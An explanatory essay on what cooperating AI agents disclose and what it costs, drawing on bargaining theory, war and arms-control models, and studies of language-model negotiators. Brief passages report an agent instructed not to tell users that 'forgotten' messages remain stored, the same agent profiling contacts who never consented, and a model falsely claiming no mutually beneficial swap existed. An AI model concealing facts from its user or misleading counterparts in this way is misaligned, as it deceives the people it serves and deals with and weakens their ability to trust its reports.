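# The information disclosure costs of cooperation among autonomous AI agents

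## What do cooperating agents disclose, and what can it cost?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, filling in forms, making payments or steering a vehicle. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When two agents with different principals deal with each other, each is the other's counterpart. Each side nearly always has some private information, meaning facts the other doesn't know, such as the most its principal would pay or what it plans to do next. Game theorists call this information a party's type. To strike deals or avoid getting in each other's way, agents have to disclose some of it, and the counterpart may then use it against the principal whose agent disclosed it.

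Personal agents already have access to a lot of information they could disclose. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent, released in September 2026, that can open a browser, negotiate on its user's behalf and sell the user's car "for more". Users choose which apps Muse connects to and whether it can only read their email or also send it. Passwords and card details are kept in secure storage, and Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them. OpenAI sells rival assistants called dots. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, gives examples such as a dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and another that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

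Muse asks its user before it sends an email or buys anything. That helps, but the agent has already read the inbox by then, and a user who approves a message to a car dealer may not notice that it reveals how much he can afford.

### Games, equilibria and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A description of a game needs only the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices.

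Suppose two delivery firms, Red and Blue, send vans through the same narrow streets. Each firm's agent can share its route plan or withhold it. If both share, the vans keep clear of each other. But a firm that sees its rival's plan while hiding its own can also reach the best customers first. The table below lists Red's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

| | Blue shares | Blue withholds |
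|---|---|---|
| **Red shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Red withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Blue shares, Red gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If Blue withholds, Red gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Red therefore does better by withholding, whatever Blue does. The same is true for Blue, so both withhold and get 1 each. This is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both firms would prefer the 3 each they would get if both shared.

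An outcome is efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. Every outcome except mutual withholding is efficient, including the lopsided ones, because efficiency doesn't depend on fairness. When Red gets 0 and Blue gets 4, for example, Red can't get more unless Blue gets less.

Any game with this pattern of payoffs is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by informing on the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet. (In the story cooperation means silence. With the vans it means talking.)

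The firms might discourage withholding by meeting every day and punishing it the next day, or by signing a contract with a penalty clause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a stranger solution. Two agents running on the same chatbot might each reason that the other will choose as it does, and so cooperate even in a single encounter. Some decision theorists accept that reasoning. Even if they are right, the agents would first have to find out that they are alike, which itself requires disclosure.

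### A used car

In the table, each side knew every payoff and was unsure only of what the other would do. Bargainers usually know less. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might be haggling over a used car. The buyer will pay up to 9,000 dollars and the seller will accept 8,000 or more, but neither agent knows the other side's limit. Any price between the two limits leaves both principals better off than no sale. Every such price is efficient, because changing it only shifts money between them. They have 1,000 dollars to divide, and at a price of 8,500 each gains 500.

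Suppose the seller's agent learns that the buyer's limit is 9,000, while the buyer's agent learns nothing in return. The seller's agent can ask for 8,950 and refuse to go lower. The buyer's agent still has reason to agree, because the deal gains it 50, but the buyer pays 450 more than under an even split. If only the seller's limit leaks, the buyer's agent can offer 8,050, and the seller receives 450 less than under an even split. If both limits leak, the agents bargain over a known surplus of 1,000, and neither has an obvious advantage. Most of the harm in this example comes from one-sided disclosure.

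Withholding information can also prevent a deal. A buyer's agent that wrongly believes the seller is desperate may refuse to go above 7,900 and walk away, losing the entire 1,000 gain from trade. Hammond and colleagues describe a trade-off between the reward of a more favourable demand and the risk that the other side refuses it. They add that the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill, so more capable agents may also face it.

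The seller also has private information about the car's condition, and the seller of a sound car wants to share it. But the seller of a bad car would make the same claim, so the buyer can't rely on what sellers say and may turn down a good car. The economist George Akerlof made this problem famous in 1970. One remedy is an independent inspection, which allows verifiable disclosure, in which the seller can withhold the inspector's report but can't alter it. No comparable inspection exists for the most a buyer would pay, at least among humans.

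### What agents disclose, and to whom

It helps to sort disclosures by content, because the same message can be harmless under one heading and expensive under another.

| Content | Example in the car sale | Use to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | The buyer's agent will view two other cars tomorrow | Time the best offer for tonight |
| Current state | The car is in a garage across town with a flat battery | Plan the viewing, or press for a discount |
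| Data about the principal | The buyer's limit is 9,000 | Ask for 8,950 |
| The agent's own code | The rule by which the agent raises its offers | Predict every later offer, or check that a promise is binding |

Unlike a human negotiator, an agent can disclose its own code. A human can't show others his thoughts to prove that he means what he says, but a program consists of text and numbers that another program can read. Hammond and colleagues mention this as one reason why AI systems might manage kinds of conditional disclosure that people cannot. Code is also the most dangerous thing to disclose, because it may contain the other items in the table. If an agent's instructions include the line "never pay more than 9,000", disclosing them reveals its limit.

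Users of Meta's Muse agent can already open its internal instructions in a file browser and export a copy of its files. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) bases its reporting on those instructions. The files include notes that Muse writes while working out how to serve its user better, so a user who sent all of them to a counterpart as proof of good faith would also reveal a fair amount about their own life.

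Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. So far the recipient has been the counterpart, which has the most immediate reason to exploit what it learns. The agents could use a go-between instead. Suppose both report their limits honestly and in confidence to a marketplace, which announces a sale at the midpoint, 8,500. Although neither agent has told the other its limit, the buyer's agent can work out from its own limit of 9,000 and the midpoint rule that the seller would have taken 8,000. It learns this too late to affect this sale, but it could use the information in the next sale between the same two parties. The marketplace also has both limits.

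A public disclosure, such as an advertisement with an asking price, reaches people the agent will never deal with and lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. An overseer, which may be the principal, the company that runs the agent, a regulator or another program, checks the agent's conduct. Meta, for example, runs a separate agent, the Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Such a check works only if the overseer can inspect what the agent sends out. The Sentinel's inspection stays on one machine, but inspection might not if the agents came from many companies. People disagree about how much overseers would have to see before such agents could safely cooperate.

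### What a disclosure can cost

The buyer lost 450 because its counterpart used what the buyer disclosed against it in the same deal. This kind of loss is the easiest to quantify, and it can happen only if the counterpart has opposed interests and is still negotiating.

A counterpart can often infer a damaging fact that nobody has disclosed. Suppose the buyer's agent offers 7,400, then 8,200, then 8,600. Each increase is half the previous one, and if that pattern continues the offers will approach 9,000, so the seller can guess that this is the buyer's limit. Or suppose the agent mentions in one message that the buyer's old car has broken down, and in another that he starts a job on Monday in a town without a railway station. Neither message mentions a price, but together they let the seller infer that the buyer needs a car soon, which is a reason to hold out for a higher offer.

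Agents are good at inferring what people have not told them. According to Time, Meta designed Muse to infer goals that its users "have not said out loud", and an example in one of its prompts records that a user responds better to short nudges after ten at night. Muse draws these inferences on its user's behalf, but a seller's agent with the same note could use it to time its final offer. Making every agent discreet does not help much either. Hammond and colleagues point out that privacy losses add up when several AI systems deal with the same person, even if each system keeps within a strict mathematical limit.

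Secondary use is the use of information for a purpose other than the one the principal disclosed it for. For example, after the car sale closes, the company behind the seller's agent could keep the figure of 9,000 and consult it when the same buyer looks for insurance. In a milder case, Muse's instructions provide for "shared lessons" among agents, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after each agent has removed names and other identifying details. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. Removing names protects the people the lessons came from, but not the people Meta's agents later use them on, because a finding about when people give way works just as well without a name. Information is also hard to take back. When a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the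 chat, and Meta instructs Muse not to mention this.

Agents can also hold and share information about people who don't use them. Meta advertises that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends when it sends dinner invitations. This helps the friends, but it also creates a record of people who may never have installed the app. Time found that Muse updates its profiles of users' contacts every hour, including contacts who don't use Muse, with details of disputes and of "tensions and alliances" in the group. A Meta spokesperson did not contest the findings and spoke of "information about others that you choose to share", but the friends didn't make that choice. Likewise, the buyer's agent might explain that its principal needs the car to drive his mother to dialysis. That discloses her medical condition, though she gets no share of the 1,000 and no agent in the negotiation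 represents her.

### Contextual integrity

The mother's case doesn't fit into a payoff table, because most people would feel that the agent had said something it shouldn't have even if the seller did nothing with the remark and the price didn't move. Explaining that reaction requires an account of privacy, and *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) draws on three. One defines privacy as limits on other people's access to information about oneself, so even a patient talking to a doctor gives up some privacy. Another defines it as control over that access, which the buyer had if he authorised his agent to talk, but his mother did not.

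The remaining account, contextual integrity, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On her view a flow of information is proper or improper according to the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Describing a flow takes five items:

- the person whom the information is about
- the sender
- the receiver
- the type of information
- the rule that conventionally governs such transfers in that setting

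Register and colleagues use the example of a doctor who gives a patient's health records to a stranger. The doctor was entitled to have the records and could properly have shared them with someone else, perhaps a specialist treating the patient, so the breach comes from the combination of sender, records and receiver.

A list of secret facts would miss some privacy mistakes, because information that isn't sensitive can still go to the wrong people. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) recounts a live demonstration from December 2024 in which OpenAI staff had ChatGPT organise a Secret Santa, the game in which each person secretly buys a present for another. They gave the model the names and the gifts and asked for an email to the group. The email listed everyone's gift to everyone and reminded them to keep their gifts a surprise. There was no attacker,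 and the data wasn't sensitive. Mireshghallah has also found leaks of this kind in tests of language models, including some in answers that acknowledged the need for privacy.

In the car sale, the buyer may properly tell his limit to his own agent, and perhaps to a bank considering a loan, but the agent may not tell the seller without the buyer's permission. The mother's dialysis should not come up in either conversation with the seller's side, regardless of its effect on the price. The two ways of counting can therefore give different results, because an agent can breach a norm without losing money, or lose 450 through a pattern of offers that breaks no norm.

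The theory is weaker where conventions have not formed. AI agents bring new senders and receivers into familiar settings, as Register and colleagues note, and may change the settings themselves. A human buyer and a car dealer have a fair idea of what each may ask the other. Two programs that can store every message indefinitely have no such conventions, so the fifth item on the list may be missing. For new flows of information, Nissenbaum proposes first identifying departures from existing norms, then weighing how each one affects the purposes of the setting and wider interests. The purpose of a car sale is a trade that both sides want, and telling the buyer about a worn clutch serves that purpose even when it costs the seller money.

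## Why can hidden information cause conflict when every side would prefer a deal?

A buyer's agent that wrongly thinks the seller is desperate can lose a sale that both principals wanted. Even agents that reason perfectly can lose such deals, and the best-known explanation comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting uses up resources that both sides could keep by settling beforehand.

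### There is nearly always a deal to be had

Suppose two people can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each person 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30 dollars.

The same arithmetic works in general. If side A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB, then both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range is cA + cB wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

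He finds two good explanations for why rational sides might still fail to reach a deal within the range. One is that they can't trust each other to keep a deal, for example because one of them is growing stronger and will want better terms later. The other is that they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

Private information isn't enough by itself to cause conflict. If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars and no split will satisfy them both. But they can't both be right, and each should suspect that the other knows something. If they shared what they know, they would find a split that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they don't because each side wants good terms as well as peace. A side may exaggerate its strength to get a better offer, or hide it to keep a military advantage.

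The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 illustrates the difficulty. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real compromises. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and also knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

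### A disputed territory

A careful bargainer can choose to risk a fight. For example, two sides dispute a territory worth 1. Side 1 offers side 2 a share, and side 2 either accepts it or fights. Side 2 wins a fight with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Only side 2 knows whether it is weak or strong. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes this kind of dispute in general terms, adapting an earlier model of war.

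A weak side 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight, and a strong one expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Each accepts any offer at least that large, so side 1 only needs to consider offering 0.2 or 0.6.

| Side 1's offer | If side 2 is weak | If side 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | Deal, side 1 keeps 0.8 | Fight, side 1 expects 0.2 |
| **0.6** | Deal, side 1 keeps 0.4 | Deal, side 1 keeps 0.4 |

Let q be the probability that side 1 assigns to side 2 being strong. The low offer is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q to side 1, and the high offer is worth 0.4, so the low offer is better whenever q is less than 2/3. If q is 1/2, side 1 makes the low offer, and half the time this leads to a fight that wastes 0.2 in total. Taking this risk is rational because side 1 would lose more by making the high offer to a weak opponent.

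If side 1 could see how strong side 2 was, it would offer 0.2 to a weak opponent and 0.6 to a strong one, and they would never fight. With q at 1/2, side 1's average result would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Side 2 would gain nothing, since it would still get 0.2 or 0.6. Side 1 gets the whole gain because only it can make an offer, but this matters for disclosure because the side that would have to reveal its secret may not benefit.

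When q is above 2/3, secrecy causes no fights, because side 1 makes the high offer whether or not side 2 is weak. A weak side 2 then gets 0.4 more than it would if side 1 knew it was weak.

### Why a strong side can't just say so

Side 1 learns nothing when side 2 announces that it is strong, because if side 1 believed the announcement and raised its offer to 0.6, a weak side 2 would make the same announcement and gain 0.4. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that nobody can check and that don't directly affect either side's payoff. Fearon proved that in a model like this one, cheap talk doesn't change side 1's offer or the risk of war, as long as side 1 doesn't pick its offers at random. In his example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted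 "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Cheap talk can still convey some information when the parties' interests are closer, and in 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much. Suppose a shipper's agent knows how urgent a cargo is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A port's agent wants to give the cargo a priority equal to its urgency, while the shipper's agent wants a priority 0.1 higher. If the port's agent took exact figures at face value, the shipper's agent would always overstate the urgency.

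The shipper can, however, credibly say whether its urgency is above or below 0.3. The port responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A shipper with an urgency of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Shippers with lower urgency therefore prefer 0.15 and those with higher urgency prefer 0.65, so neither group gains by lying. If the shipper wanted 0.25 more than its due, even this vague message would not be credible. In the territorial dispute, side 2 wants the largest possible offer whether it is strong or weak, so it cannot credibly convey its strength.

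A side can try to make its claim believable by sending a signal that a weaker side would not want to send. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. The most convincing signals, however, may themselves make war more likely. In the territorial example, no one would send such a signal. A strong side 2 would have to spend more than a weak one would to be believed, and side 1 would then offer it 0.6, which is what it expects from fighting anyway. For the same reason, it gains nothing by letting inspectors in, and in DiGiovanni and Clifton's version the inspectors would also discover a weak point that side 1 could attack.

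It is less clear how many real wars start this way. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as evidence that they were less likely to win, though they often did revise their view of how willing the opponent was to fight. Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The example supports Gartzke's point, since with q at 1/2 the same offer leads to peace or to a fight depending on something side 1 can't see. This is a serious problem for a historian of one war, but less so for someone who runs thousands of bargaining agents and wants to know how often they will fail to reach a deal.

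### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Side 1 dictated the terms of that dispute, but fairer rules might not have avoided the loss. In the car sale, a marketplace collected both agents' limits in confidence and set the price halfway between them. This worked because both agents reported their limits honestly, even though they had good reason not to.

Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars. A buyer whose limit is 9,000 dollars does best against honest sellers by reporting a limit of about 7,667. The buyer misses some deals but pays less in the others, and its average gain rises from 800 dollars to about 1,067. Sellers have a similar reason to overstate their limits.

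Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules can fully cure this. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item, under the following conditions:

- Each side knows its own limit but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two limits are independent.
- Every limit within a side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
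- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can stay out if, knowing its own limit, it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem covers haggling, auctions and mediation.

The size of the loss depends on the probabilities. In the car example, g is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, on a scale where 5,000 dollars is 0 and 10,000 dollars is 1. Positive values of g have a probability density of 1 − g. If everyone knew both limits, every sale with a positive g would go ahead, and the average gain over all pairs of buyers and sellers would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure available under private information completes a sale only when g is at least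 1/4, so its average gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. This procedure loses 7 in every 16 worthwhile sales but only about 16% of the total gain, because the lost sales are the ones with the least to gain.

One procedure that achieves this is a sealed-bid market, in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In one equilibrium, a buyer with limit v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with limit c asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For the car, that gap is 1,250 dollars. The buyer with a limit of 9,000 dollars bids about 8,083 and the seller with a limit of 8,000 asks 8,250, so they miss a sale that would have produced a combined gain of 1,000 dollars.

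An outsider could get both sides to report their limits honestly by subsidizing the trade. The buyer would pay the limit the seller reported, and the seller would receive the limit the buyer reported, so neither could improve its own price by lying. But the outsider would have to cover the difference, which averages 833 dollars over all pairs and equals the entire gain from trade.

Even rules that reward honesty don't guarantee it from language models. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. The samples are small, and the item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time.

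The theorem also assumes that agents can lie about their limits. It would not apply to an agent that could prove its limit, but the agent would have to reveal the limit to prove it.

### When interests agree

Agents can fail to coordinate even when neither has a reason to hide anything. Two vans that meet in a narrow lane will collide if one keeps to its left and the other to its right. Both drivers' agents want to avoid this, and neither cares which side they use. A convention of keeping left solves the problem. So does a message from one agent saying it will keep left, because it would gain nothing by lying. Neither agent needs to know the other's destination, cargo or deadline.

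Fearon treats one kind of military crisis in the same way. If each state would attack only because it expected the other to attack, he thinks the two could easily resolve the crisis by talking. They lack a shared expectation that neither will attack, and they can create one without revealing private information.

A convention such as a traffic light can coordinate two delivery vans without their agents disclosing anything. The light signals one van to go and the other to wait, and each does best to obey as long as the other does. But an ordinary light doesn't take urgency into account, so the van with the more urgent delivery sometimes has to wait. If that matters enough, the agents have to disclose how urgent their deliveries are, and then each has a reason to exaggerate so that its van goes first.

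### What language-model agents do

Agents built on language models usually reach a deal when one is possible. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Neither side knew the other's price limit or whether any price would suit both. When such a price existed, agents reached a deal 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role.

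That is far better than the 9 in 16 in the worked example, but the comparison overstates the models' skill. Sellers' limits were always below the product's lowest past price, while buyers' limits could exceed the highest, so there was often a wide range of prices that both sides could accept.

In the territorial dispute, a greedier offer means more fights. But as a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit and still closed 95.6% of possible deals, taking 77% of the gains. This is probably because o3 had up to ten rounds to lower its price, whereas side 1 in the dispute had only one offer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals of any buyer.

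Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared AI agents with the equilibrium for perfectly rational bargainers. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew whether demand for its product was high or low. The experiment covered 9,840 negotiations and nine models. In the core set of 2,160, where each model faced a copy of itself, 98.9% ended in agreement, and the agents captured 95.4% of the possible gain before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After losses from delay, the agents kept only 66% of the possible gain, while perfectly rational bargainers would have kept 96%.

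Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer refuses, so the response reveals the buyer's type. The models playing sellers instead tended to propose a quantity suited to average demand. High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones to get better terms, as theory predicts, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when theory predicts they would do it most. The models also split the gains more evenly than predicted. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, buyers got 40% of the gains instead of 13%. Liang and Xu didn't test a version in which the seller knew the buyer's demand, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was due to hidden information.

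In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew, using ten recent models. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item. The researchers told some pairs only whether a profitable price existed, and told others each side's exact price limit. With six messages allowed, knowing the exact limits raised seven models' scores on a measure that rewards both reaching a deal and dividing the gains evenly. For xAI's Grok 4.7, knowing the limits raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100% but made the deals extremely lopsided. A Grok seller that made the first offer took 98.7% of the gains.

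In a sealed-bid auction with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Knowing the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so offers often fell short of asking prices.

Fearon's mechanism can't explain these failed sales, because nothing was hidden. They look more like a coordination problem. Once a buyer and a seller know each other's limits, any price in between is an equilibrium if both name it, but the sale fails if the buyer offers less than the seller asks. A convention of splitting the difference could have saved many of these sales.

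In a third game, where agents swapped goods that they valued differently, more detail helped when the problem was harder. With two kinds of goods, exact values lowered the total gains of some models and raised those of others. With ten kinds, where good swaps are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models. The researchers supplied only true facts in all three games, but agents in the bargaining and swapping games could also reveal more or mislead each other in conversation. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no swap would benefit both sides, but its Gemini counterpart disputed this and secured a swap with the largest possible total gain.

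*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that when only one side of a car sale knew both limits, that side oddly got less than half of the available gain on average, for all five models tested. A seller that knew the buyer's limit could have asked for nearly all of it. Instead, the average price fell below an even split by 8% to 21% of the available gain when only the seller knew both limits, and rose above it by 13% to 18% when only the buyer did. These averages include only completed deals, so they leave out any sales that the uninformed side lost by demanding too much. Still, a principal can't assume that current agents will exploit everything they learn, or that future agents will exploit as little.

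Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator. This third copy of the model proposed a swap to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or refused. When the mediator had everyone's exact values, the four models tested came close to the maximum on the same two-good markets where direct negotiation went better with rankings alone.

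## When does the monitoring that enforces a deal make the deal unsafe?

Even after two sides find a deal, each needs to know that the other will keep it. Fearon treated doubt about this as a separate cause of war. Inspections can reduce that doubt, but an inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons also sees its fences, radar and empty storerooms. Monitoring strong enough to prove that a state is keeping its word may also show its rival how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

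### One state watches and the other might arm

In their model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. Each values next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's. A either offers a split or starts a conflict, which can mean an invasion, sanctions or a build-up of its own forces. B then chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.

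If B accepts, it can secretly try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, and B can then demand a better split. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B lets inspectors in than when B is closed and A has to rely on spies and satellites.

The trade-off arises because opening up lets A learn where B is weak, which can make A do better in a conflict and B do worse. Without a deal, B therefore stays closed to hide its weaknesses, even though everyone knows it is arming.

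A deal without inspectors works only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. G is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught and punished, and k is what B must spend to try. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because A detects a failed attempt. S is the surplus the deal creates compared with punishment, which is the most A can offer as a reward for good behaviour. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

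A deal with inspectors must meet the same requirement at the higher τ, with S and G adjusted because A could now punish B while B is exposed. It must also meet a security requirement, which (slightly rearranged) is

δW + [δ(λN + (1 − λ)V) − k] ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

W is A's payoff from a conflict while B is open. The square bracket is B's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, which is N if the attempt succeeds and V, its payoff without a deal, if it fails. The right-hand side is the value of all future periods. That value must be large enough to give A at least what it could win by attacking while B is open, and B at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming.

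### A case with no safe level of monitoring

Let δ be 0.9, so all periods together are worth 10. Without a deal, A attacks, and the conflict leaves A with 6 and B with 2. A newly armed B would get 9. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.18 and succeeds one time in five. From outside, A detects 20% of failed attempts.

S is then 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 and G is 9 − 2 = 7. B expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 7 − 0.18 = 1.08 by cheating and to lose only about 0.65, so it cheats. To deter B, A would have to detect half of all failed attempts.

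Inspectors could achieve that, but suppose every extra ten percentage points of detection also shifts 0.25 from B to A in a conflict. Walking out is worth 2.88 to B, so the security requirement becomes 0.9W + 2.88 ≤ 9. The deal is therefore secure only if W, A's payoff from attacking, is at most 6.8.

| Failed attempts A detects | A's payoff from conflict | B's expected loss from cheating | B's expected gain from cheating | Requirement not met |
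|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (closed) | 6.00 | 0.65 | 1.08 | Transparency |
| 50% | 6.75 | 1.08 | 1.22 | Transparency |
| 60% | 7.00 | 1.22 | 1.26 | Both |
| 70% | 7.25 | 1.37 | 1.31 | Security |
| 100% | 8.00 | 1.80 | 1.44 | Security |

B won't be deterred until A detects about 64% of failed attempts, but A becomes too tempted to attack once it detects more than 52%, so no detection rate supports a deal. If each ten points shifted only 0.1, any detection rate above about 54% would support one.

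If monitoring didn't shift the balance of power, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave A no worse off. On this account, fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is rare, because inspection could remove that fear if inspection were harmless. In Coe and Vaynman's version of the model where both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

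### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was then trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

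Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have satisfied Washington if they had been intrusive enough, since American investigators later searched the country at modest cost. But those investigators worked under a military occupation, so their success shows that a thorough search was possible but not that a government could have survived allowing one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused the inspections that a limit on aircraft would have required, partly because they would have revealed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had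 promised to defend France, a friendly country, against Germany, and it feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how weak its forces were.

A 1964 proposal to freeze the number of American and Soviet missiles failed because neither country wanted the other's inspectors in its factories. By 1972 both had good satellites, and they signed SALT I. The agreement limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, instead of missiles because satellites could count launchers.

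The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Critics had objected that the proposal would open even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both a banned missile and a permitted one with an identical first stage. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner, installed at the plant's gate, that measured only the second stage, where the two missiles differed. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that the Soviets later complained about images several centimetres larger than agreed.

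These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that doesn't mean the trade-off caused all of that spending. Other explanations include domestic hawks, a belief in nuclear superiority, and a wish to limit only offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the interwar records that calling a weapon offensive made any difference, since each state called the weapons it relied on defensive. They also argue that stricter inspections would have satisfied the hawks, but that the trade-off ruled out such inspections. This is plausible but hard to test, because negotiating positions are unreliable evidence of what either side feared. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad.

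The recent record also suggests that politics affects whether states reach agreements, independently of how well they can monitor each other. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although satellites didn't get worse. Coe and Vaynman's conjecture that better sensors lead to more agreements doesn't by itself explain that drop. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

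### Proving that a warhead is real without showing it

The gate scanner worked by collecting less information. Similarly, New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their shape, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Confirming that an object is a genuine warhead is harder, because any measurement detailed enough to expose a fake would also reveal the design. One solution is a machine that keeps the measurement secret and shows only a green or red light. But then the inspectors must trust that their hosts haven't rigged the machine, and the hosts must trust that it doesn't leak the measurement.

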